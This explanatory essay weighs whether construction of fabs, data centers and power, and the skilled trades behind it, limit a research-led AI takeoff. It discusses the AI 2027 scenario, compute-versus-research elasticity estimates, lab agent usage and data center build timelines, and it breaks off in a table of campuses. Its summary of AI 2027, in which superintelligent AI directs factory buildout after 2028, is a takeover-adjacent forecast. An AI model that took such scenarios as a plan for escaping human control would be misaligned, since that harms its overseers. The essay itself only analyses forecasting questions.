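# Construction labor and the physical buildout of data centers and power as limits on an AI takeoff led by research

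## The argument that AI progress waits on construction

AI systems run on specialized computer chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers, large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Over the past decade the systems have improved because researchers found better algorithms and companies spent far more on compute, the computing capacity used for AI. People measure compute in chips, operations per second or money.

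Some forecasters expect AI to take over the work of improving AI. Better AI would then do better research, which would yield still better AI, and progress that now takes years might take months. Many writers call this an intelligence explosion. A more exact name is research-led takeoff, since AI research drives it. One reply to such forecasts is that research also needs chips and buildings, and that people have to build them. Set out as four premises and a conclusion, the reply runs:

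1. Faster AI research needs more compute.
2. More compute needs fabs (factories that make chips), data centers, power plants and grid lines.
3. Building these needs skilled trades, the occupations that people learn through apprenticeship, such as electrician, pipefitter, welder and lineworker.
4. Machines will take over those trades later than they take over research.
5. So a research-led takeoff can go no faster than construction.

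Much of the argument's force comes from lead time, the time from the decision to build something to its first useful output. If a data center has a lead time of two years, an AI that becomes an excellent researcher and immediately requests a new data center will wait two years to run its first experiment there. That is a long wait if research is moving at many times its old speed.

The argument combines premises from different writers, and some who accept its conclusion would reject one of its steps.

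### AI 2027 and its compute forecast

The argument's clearest target is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In March 2027 an invented company, OpenBrain, has an AI that codes better than any human engineer. With 200,000 copies running, the company's algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI help. They improve ten times as fast by June and fifty times as fast by September. In December OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. When they published, Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were later. Scott Alexander, one of the five, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

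Its assumptions about compute are much more modest. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. The forecast reaches that rate by assuming that chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, and the supply of memory limit the growth in chip area. The forecast then calculates power use from the number of chips. AI data centers draw 15 gigawatts (GW) in 2025 and 62 GW in 2027, so the scenario needs some 47 GW of new capacity in two years, before AI has sped up any building.

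AI also doesn't speed up construction during the takeoff. By June 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times faster than normal, while compute grows at its usual rate. Algorithms and compute had each supplied about half of AI progress before, so the overall speed-up is (10 + 1)/2, or about 5.5 times.

OpenBrain gets much of its extra compute by taking it from other uses. In Dean's projection, the leading company's share of the world's AI compute rises from about 5% to between 15% and 20%, and the share of its own compute that goes to research experiments rises from 4% to 35%. Experiments therefore get about 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and about 5 million in late 2027, a 500-fold increase, while the world's stock grows perhaps fifteenfold. The remaining factor of about thirty requires no construction. Dean offers the internal split only as a best guess, and a company can make such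 a shift only once, since it cannot use more chips than exist. Still, this is a real gap in premise 2, because one company can get much more compute without anyone building more.

Much of premise 1 holds in the same projection. The company uses only about 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, because a larger share would leave too many researchers with too few chips for their experiments.

So far the world has roughly kept pace with the compute side of the scenario. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Dean had projected 18 million for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts growth since 2022 at about 3.3 times a year, faster than Dean's 2.25. It also reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity in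 2025 and forecasts internally that it will reach "low double-digit" GW in 2027, compared with Dean's 10 GW for the leading company. These figures are limited evidence about construction, because OpenAI's 2027 number is a plan and the January count is based on chip sales, which may include chips that are not yet in a building with power.

In AI 2027, physical production takes off only after superintelligence. In the darker of its two endings, the United States and China open special economic zones in 2028, where governments waive most regulation. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI arrive in large numbers, and the AI directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses "in every detail of factory construction". By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. This directly challenges premise 3, because the workers provide only manual labor and rely on the AI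 for skill.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander gives a historical precedent for rapid industrial conversion. During the Second World War, the US government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later it was producing a bomber an hour. The AI 2027 scenario supposes that superintelligences could do something comparable in one year. Alexander says he is skeptical of that step.

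Skeptics, as Alexander also fairly summarizes them, expect compute shortages to slow AI progress, and factory build times and regulation to slow its effect on the economy. They therefore predict a gradual takeoff over decades. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think compute shortages will cause little or no delay. If they are right, build times would slow only an economy that already contains superintelligences.

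### Three ways AI could speed itself up

The disagreement is easier to follow with three feedback loops kept apart, because construction bears on each of them differently.

- In the **software loop**, AI improves AI algorithms, which yields better AI on the same chips. It needs no building at all, so only premise 1 stands in its way.
- In the **chip technology loop**, AI designs better chips, which existing factories then produce. It needs no new fabs, though someone still has to make the chips and install them where there is power.
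- In the **chip production loop**, AI and robots build more chip factories and more chips. Every premise in the list applies to it.

AI 2027 relies almost entirely on the software loop until 2028. Dean expects AI to help design chips in 2027, but only to slight effect. He forecasts that the average chip made that year will be 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, compared with 2.2 times on the ordinary trend. The construction argument therefore works only if the software loop cannot get far by itself. Unless premise 1 holds, even strong evidence that fabs and power plants are slow to build does not show that the loop would be limited.

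### The broad-automation view

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will change the economy mainly by taking over ordinary work of all kinds, and that research and development (R&D) will account for only a small part of that change.

Erdil and Barnett start from the sources of past growth. US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to R&D by private firms, and they attribute about the same amount to public R&D, so R&D accounts for about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings. American employers also spend some 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor in R&D. An AI able to do any job would therefore create more value if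 it were used across the economy than if it were used in laboratories.

This argument seems persuasive about where the money is, but it is less informative about how fast AI itself can improve. A company could earn nearly all its revenue from office work and still use its best models to improve its own algorithms, which is roughly what OpenBrain does.

Erdil and Barnett make a separate argument about AI research, which amounts to premise 1. Research needs both thought and experimental data, and if neither can easily replace the other, a software-driven acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. The next step is what they call "the physical work of obtaining more GPUs", the processors on which most AI runs. AI could speed up that work too, but only if companies had already deployed it throughout the chip supply chain and probably well beyond. The main dispute is over how far thought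 can replace experiments, and Erdil and Barnett say no good estimate exists.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, took this further and contrasted this view with AI 2027. Erdil expects no substantial acceleration, in the economy or in algorithms, "until much of the economy has already been automated". Erdil estimates about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress runs ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's compute no more than doubles. Erdil's median estimate is about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, meaning jobs people can do from home.

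Part of the reason for that long wait is physical. Erdil guesses that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. At 10^15 operations per second for each brain, the world's eight billion people come to about 8 × 10^24. All the data center chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10^21, roughly 2,000 times less. Better chips would close part of that gap, and the rest would require more construction. The estimate is loose, since nobody knows how efficiently future AI will use its chips, but it shows why someone might think that automating office work alone requires an enormous amount of construction.

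Erdil still expects rapid economic growth. On the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu, with whom he founded a company that aims to automate all work, dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion but predicted an economic one. They expect AI progress to accelerate along with the economy as a whole.

The broad-automation view fits premise 4 badly. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. They expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work. If those jobs included the building trades, human builders would not hold up automated research at any stage.

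But medical scientists handle tissue samples and toxic chemicals, while AI researchers mostly work at a keyboard, and only AI research matters for a research-led takeoff. Erdil replies that a researcher's real working environment is messy, so automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. Even if that is right, remote work doesn't include manual jobs like pipefitting, so Premise 4 can still hold as a comparison between screen work and manual work.

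### Moravec's paradox

The usual reason for expecting manual work to be automated last is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation, known as Moravec's paradox, that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines, while the reverse is true of formal reasoning. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Moravec argued that perception and movement are harder for engineers to reproduce because natural selection has had longer to perfect them.

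*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) reconstructs this explanation step by step. The human genome has three billion base pairs, far too few to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. Evolution must therefore have shaped the brain's general layout and its way of learning, and the rest comes from each person's experience. Erdil estimates that by age 30 a brain has performed between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, no more than today's leading AI systems use in training, and it has seen much less data. Since people still outperform those systems at many things, the brain's advantage there must lie in better algorithms.

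Erdil expects the better algorithms in skills that are old enough for selection to have had time to work on them and that mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too recent. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when other animals communicate badly.

This also explains why the paradox surprises people. Natural selection has left everyone about equally good at the skills it favored most strongly, and people assume that a skill everyone has is easy. As a rough test, Erdil suggests that the wider the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the sooner AI should take over the task. A commenter on the essay objected that Olympic gymnasts are also far better than the rest of us. Another replied that an ordinary person can finish a marathon in about four and a half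 times the record time, but a similar allowance of extra time would not let the same person beat a chess champion.

In the resulting forecast, AI automates the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, including AI research, along with software engineering, digital art and some of the work of senior managers. It automates the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. The order depends on how much dexterity a job requires, not on whether it requires physical presence, so the work of teachers and pharmacists is not a hard case.

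Erdil calls this evolutionary account speculative. A more specific weakness for the construction argument is that the account predicts the order in which jobs will be automated but not the dates. Plumbers may well be automated later than programmers, but the gap could be two years or twenty. Erdil also expects tasks to be automated sooner where AI can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, so a company that found a cheap way to collect data on manual work could shorten the gap even if the evolutionary account is right.

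### A weak version and a strong one

The conclusion, that a research-led takeoff can go no faster than construction, hides two claims of very different strength.

The weak version of the argument is that construction slows a takeoff. AI research speeds up, but by less than it would if chips were unlimited. This assumes only that compute helps research and that building takes time, and the AI 2027 scenario already includes it. In September 2027 of that scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast as a human. Its algorithmic progress speeds up only about fiftyfold, because experiments have to wait for compute. Evidence that compute holds research back to some degree therefore does not count against the scenario.

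The strong version of the argument holds that construction prevents a takeoff until robots can build. Erdil's 2025 essay comes closest to this claim, although it discusses automating much of the economy, not construction robots in particular. The strong version requires much stronger premises. Extra research effort must be a poor substitute for compute, because otherwise AI could drive a takeoff by improving its own software. Human crews must be unable to expand quickly, even with AI planning the work and guiding new workers through it. The gap between automated research and automated construction must also be long. If capable robots arrive two years after capable AI researchers, the strong version implies only a two-year delay.

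In an intermediate case, the software loop might run for some months on existing chips and then stall. AI 2027 includes a worked example in which AI makes algorithmic research 100 times faster, and the cost of training a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, halves five to ten times within weeks or months before it levels off. The stall in that example comes from diminishing returns, not a shortage of chips. Even with the stall, training would by then cost between 1/32 and about 1/1,000 of what it did before, without any new construction.

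## Whether AI research can speed up without new computing capacity

How far the software loop can get by itself depends on what researchers use chips for and how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of them.

### What AI researchers use chips for

Companies use research compute in three ways. They train the models they later release. They run experiments, because theory rarely predicts whether a new algorithm will work. A researcher trains one small model with the new algorithm and another without it, then compares the two. Companies also run AI agents, which write code, launch experiments and check results with little supervision.

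*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If an experiment needs at least a hundredth of the compute used by those final runs combined to be informative, OpenAI could have run at most about 900 experiments that year.

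Agents used very little compute until recently. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the best models. One percent of the lower figure would be 330,000 agents, slightly more than OpenBrain runs in September 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario. AI could therefore greatly increase research effort using chips that factories will soon have delivered. Increasing the number of experiments is harder, and the dispute is about how much that matters.

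### The formula behind the ceiling

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity (CES) production function. Tom Davidson applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI:

pace = [a × C^r + (1 − a) × E^r]^(1/r)

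C is the compute available for research, and E is research effort, the combined thinking of human and AI researchers. Both are multiples of today's level, as is the pace at which algorithms improve, so when C = 1 and E = 1, the pace is also 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters compared with effort. The exponent r equals (s − 1)/s, where s is the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.7 means that if compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers, a company will use about 7% more compute per researcher.

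If AI supplies unlimited research effort while compute stays at 1, an elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the speed of progress. In this range r is negative, so E^r shrinks toward zero as E grows and the formula approaches a^(1/r). With equal weights, a is 1/2 and the ceiling is 2^(1/|r|). An r of −0.2 gives 2^5, or 32. An elasticity of 0.7 gives an r of about −0.43 and a ceiling of 2^2.33, or about 5. A company's algorithms could then never improve more than about five times as fast as they do today, however many AI researchers it ran and however clever they were. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes C^a × E^(1−a), which has no ceiling. Above 1, effort replaces compute even more easily.

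Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other industries imply exponents from −1.2 to −0.15, which means ceilings from about 2 to about 100. A company would approach its ceiling slowly, though. With equal weights and unchanged compute, the formula gives these paces, as multiples of today's:

| Research effort | Elasticity 0.7 (exponent −0.43) | Elasticity 0.83 (exponent −0.2) | Elasticity 1 (exponent 0) |
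|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.0 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | no ceiling |

Davidson says the difference between −0.2 and 0 is small until effort has grown at least a thousandfold. That threshold seems a little high, since the difference is already a factor of three at that point. Over the first tenfold increase, however, even 0.7 and 1 are hard to tell apart.

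The ceiling depends on the weights as much as on the elasticity. Davidson chose equal weights because AI companies compete hard for both researchers and chips, which suggests that neither input is close to useless at the margin. Spending is a more direct guide, because if a company divides its budget sensibly, the weight on compute should equal compute's share of research costs. In one Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Giving compute the remaining two-thirds of the weight lowers the ceiling of 32 to about 8, and the ceiling of 5 to about 2.6.

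If research labor and compute have equal weights and compute is fixed, the fiftyfold speed-up in AI 2027 requires an elasticity of substitution between them of at least 0.85. In the scenario, though, OpenBrain's experiments get far more chips than before, so a somewhat lower elasticity would be enough.

### Epoch AI's case for a low ceiling

In their Epoch AI essay on broad automation, Erdil and Barnett took the elasticity of 0.7 from a 2014 study of labor and capital in US manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. At that elasticity, they argued, a software-driven takeoff would end before it made algorithms even ten times as efficient.

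They also found that, among the software fields they studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress in algorithms, each about three- to fourfold a year. They took this to mean that experiments matter, but acknowledged that it can't show how far research effort could replace them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anything that tripled annually would fit the pattern. Headcount at the leading AI companies, for example, also grew two- to threefold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

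Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment had already automated large parts of research without an explosion of progress. This is a reason to doubt that partial automation would cause one, but the remaining human work may limit a partly automated laboratory. The example is weak evidence about what happens when AI does all the thinking and only compute is scarce.

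In the later essay on multi-decade timelines, Erdil objected more specifically that many of the most important algorithmic improvements seem to help only large models. Experiments on small models would then miss them, and a company that stopped adding compute would have no reason to expect its software progress to continue at the old rate.

Erdil nevertheless described the bottleneck arguments as "not very strong". If they failed, Erdil would consider a software-only takeoff about as likely as not. The 10% odds of a tenfold acceleration on nearly fixed compute therefore mostly reflect a judgment about how well those arguments will hold up.

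### Davidson's case for a higher one

Davidson accepts the formula as a rough description but doubts that numbers from manufacturing belong in it. Economists find elasticities hard to measure even in factories. Their studies usually cover changes in the ratio of labor to capital of about a factor of two, while a software takeoff would change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

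Studies that follow firms for longer tend to find higher elasticities, and an elasticity of 1 describes long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a firm can't do much with extra workers and the same machines in the short run, but over time it invents ways of working that suit its new mix. This takes years or decades in an economy, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their own work in days or weeks. In the extreme case, they could replace an experiment by working through a neural network's arithmetic themselves. This would be extremely inefficient, but it shows that thinking and experiments are not strictly separate inputs.

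Davidson also objects to treating compute as the scarce input at all. What researchers need is experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Skeptics answer that useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, which grow along with the models. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from much smaller experiments. History seems to support him. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

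That last point is uncertain because, as one reader of the note pointed out, a company that moves from $1 million models to $100 million models can raise its experiment budget in proportion and run as many near-frontier experiments as before. The number of these experiments may have dropped worldwide but held steady within each leading laboratory.

Davidson's two most important arguments are specific to AI research. First, AI can improve in several ways, including through small experiments, better experimental design, better training data and better tools around existing models, and a shortage of compute would have to block all of them to stop progress. Second, Davidson finds the implied limits on the speed-up too low to believe. With unlimited superintelligent researchers, a company could improve every part of its software, stop failing experiments early and choose far better ideas to test,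 while a washing-machine factory has no similar options. Davidson considers a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold doubtful, and so puts the exponent between −0.2 and 0.

The argument here rests on intuition about the quantity in dispute, as Davidson partly concedes, so a skeptic could accept that the maximum is low. Forethought's note ends with a 10–40% chance of a software takeoff despite compute limits, but for a more extreme event than the one Erdil gives a 10% chance. Davidson's event requires algorithmic gains equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute within a year. That is more than ten years of progress at today's rate, at which algorithms become roughly three times as efficient each year. Erdil's event requires only a few months of progress at ten times the usual pace.

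One reader who commented on the note objected to the formula from the opposite direction. The reader said that over about 13 years the compute available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of some 100 million, and human research labor by a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000. The reader argued that if each input were a poor substitute for the other, one should have become the sole bottleneck long ago and the other nearly worthless. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but they have not.

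Davidson found this a persuasive objection to the simple formula and moved further toward an exponent near zero. The objection is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has hardly changed while effective research labor has grown perhaps tenfold.

The same reader imagined a company with all of OpenAI's chips, but with staff who think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. That company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps by a factor of ten, and there is no obvious reason why the gains from faster and better thinking should stop at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson thought this the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. A skeptic can answer that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas OpenAI's researchers keep asking for more.

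Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so the number of rounds a company can run in a week may limit its research even when it has plenty of chips.

### Measuring the elasticity inside AI companies

The useful evidence on whether AI research can speed up without new computing capacity is how strongly companies shifted toward chips as chips became far cheaper relative to researchers. The amounts of compute and labor they used cannot settle the question alone, because those amounts also reflect the price change. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of this shift in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

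One study estimated how easily research effort can substitute for compute, and the result depended on how it measured the compute input. When the input is compute itself, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means that research effort replaces compute easily and a fixed supply of compute does not cap progress. When the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, the estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra research effort achieves nothing without more large experiments.

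Neither number is strong evidence, because there are only 27 observations and the data on research compute are poor. Whitfill and Wu had a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. You's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 puts spending on experiments at nine times spending on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio were constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time.

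The near-frontier estimate is affected most. Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute from training compute and then controlled for training compute, so the same series appears on both sides of the equation. With training compute held constant, the estimate measures only whether staff numbers moved with relative wages.

The estimate that favors a takeoff is fragile too. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. They call the result similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling on how much research can speed up without more compute. With equal weights, that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace.

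More than a year later, Cunningham and colleagues still called the evidence on this elasticity inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

In one model, AI progress keeps accelerating without any growth in human staff or compute when the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

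- The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. They set it at 1, since efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and use the relation between that score and training compute.
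- The response of research effort to capability is how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point on the index. Nobody has measured this well.

The third number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research for each point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points from February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. That averages about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated the gain, so the true average was probably lower. But a point gained today probably speeds up research more than a point did in early 2025, which the average doesn't show. Two of the researchers later wrote for METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI systems can do, that none of the proposed bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it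 and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The calculation also assumes that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others that contradicts this and supports Erdil's objection. It found that algorithms improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what could follow with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. After that, AI researchers could keep designing better algorithms, but these would not raise capability without more training compute.

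They also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected models to keep growing, and might look for different ones if compute stopped growing. This would explain the same data.

Factors other than chip supply can limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI improves only one of two components that both use compute, the other soon accounts for nearly all the compute used, and improving the first further saves almost nothing. Software that already runs at half its theoretical maximum can at most double its efficiency. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 Epoch AI report that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results.

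### What AI agents have changed so far

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of research automation inside a company. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's follow-up report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the same trend.

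By October the agents were completing 46% of their assigned two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, with task length measured by how long a person would take. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. Since researchers choose which tasks to delegate, these rates probably overstate what the agents can do.

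Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

All of this measures research effort, which is only one input to progress. If an agent's working day is worth as much as a person's, which is a generous assumption, total effort at OpenAI in August was about four times what its people supplied alone. The production function then gives a pace of 1.8 times the old one at an elasticity of 0.7, and 2.0 times at an elasticity of 1. No company can measure its progress precisely enough to tell these two rates apart. Evidence from inside the companies will be of little use for estimating the ceiling until agents have multiplied research effort perhaps a hundredfold.

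There are hints that limited compute already holds researchers back. OpenAI has said that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per researcher there reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown, so the record does not show that agents got more experiments out of the same compute. That month, OpenAI restricted research on its newest models, the Astra class, for security reasons. The following week, the number of chips assigned to that work fell by 59%, and researchers moved enough other work onto the freed chips to make up about 85% of the drop, which suggests that they had experiments waiting. Spending on compute is also growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

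### How much falling prices help

AI developers and users also get more out of each chip than they used to. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that since 2023 the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) explains the method, which tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games over time.

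Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats an example of falling prices. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of the questions on a doctoral-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. In mid-2026, a newer model matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold drop in under 18 months.

Better chips explain only a small part of the 13-fold annual drop. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's recent GB300 delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, or roughly 1.5 times as much each year. Most of the drop must come from better algorithms, small models that learn from large ones, and perhaps thinner profit margins. Much of this is the kind of progress that the software loop would speed up, and that part needed no new buildings.

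But research agents mostly use the newest models on the hardest tasks, so they gain much less from cheaper AI than the 13-fold figure suggests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5 to 10 times a year, while the cost of running the best models rose 3 to 18 times. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models and found that prices adjusted for quality only about halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models work through many more steps before they answer.

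### What a capped speed-up would amount to

A ceiling of 5 would still allow a large speedup. If algorithms improved five times as fast for a year, they would become 3^5, or 243, times as efficient instead of three times.

But the pace would not hold for a year, because ideas get harder to find. In the past, research effort had to triple every year for efficiency to keep tripling. In the simplest model that fits this history, a fixed amount of effort adds the same amount of efficiency each year, so the percentage gains shrink. A company that jumped straight to a ceiling of 5 and stayed there would make its algorithms about 6.5 times as efficient in one year, equal to about 1.7 years of ordinary progress. This fits Erdil and Barnett's claim that the acceleration would die out before a tenfold gain. In the second year, efficiency would less than double, which is slower than today's trend.

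With a ceiling of 32, the first year would bring a 36-fold gain, or 3.3 years of ordinary progress. Another version of the model, in which ideas get harder to find more slowly but extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, fits the same history and gives gains of about 14-fold and 350-fold, or 2.4 and 5.3 ordinary years. None of these comes near the 100,000-fold gain in Davidson's definition of a software takeoff, which would need a much higher ceiling or better returns to research than the past few years suggest. Whitfill and Wu reached the same conclusion more generally. If the elasticity is below 1, algorithms can improve explosively on fixed compute only if each discovery makes the next one easier, and in that case human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

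If AI made several years of progress in one year, it could go from roughly matching human researchers to clearly surpassing them, and perhaps also the engineers who design chips and plan factories. A company might get that far without any new construction.

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research effort is below 1, then once research is automated, each delayed data center would slow AI progress more than it does now. Under the formula, the ceiling on the pace of progress rises in proportion to compute, so a company with unlimited research effort would double its pace whenever it doubled its chips. Today, with equal weights on compute and research effort, doubling the chips alone would raise the pace by only about 40%.

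## How a data center is built and where projects are delayed

Once a company has gained what it can from better algorithms and from reassigning its chips, it needs more buildings to get more compute. The largest AI data centers are campuses of several near-identical buildings that together draw about a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes. Engineers usually quote IT power, the power that the computing equipment alone draws. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%, according to Epoch AI, so a campus with 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power needs about a gigawatt or more in total.

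### The order of work

A developer first needs land, a source of power and permits, and can pursue all three at once. Many developers apply in several regions and keep only the best site. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, count a project as serious once it has at least two of the three. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells forecasts of data center capacity. They say it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data center. Goldman Sachs puts the typical build at 18 to 24 months after the permits arrive, so in slow cases about half the time passes before construction starts.

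The developer also has to order heavy electrical equipment at this stage, mainly transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which distributes and cuts off the current. Most of the critical items take more than a year to arrive. Large, experienced companies order them while they are still planning the building.

Construction then follows a fixed order until the roof is on. Machine operators clear and level the land, concrete crews pour the foundations, ironworkers put up the steel frame, and roofers close the building. Meanwhile, other crews can build the substation that brings in high-voltage power and set up the chillers, which remove heat from the cooling water.

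Most of the skilled-trade work comes after the roof is on. Electricians install the switchgear and backup batteries and run cable to the halls where the computers will stand. Pipefitters and welders build the cooling loops. Technicians test each system and then all of them together, a stage called commissioning. They also install the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Some of these steps can overlap. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, racks began arriving about three months before the first building was fully running.

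Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the first running computers unless power or cooling is visibly missing. For a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, it adds six months to the completion dates in state filings. These are rules of thumb, but they imply that builders typically spend five or six months working mostly inside a finished shell.

The large campuses that Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt (2026).

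### Four campuses compared

Epoch AI dates these projects from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. All capacities are IT power.

| Campus | Work on site began | First computers running | Later capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | April 2024, in an existing factory | August 2024, 35 MW | 340 MW after 15 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025, beside an existing building | October 2025, 239 MW | 946 MW after nearly 16 months |
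| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024, on cleared land | September 2025, 103 MW | 824 MW after 29 months (estimate) |
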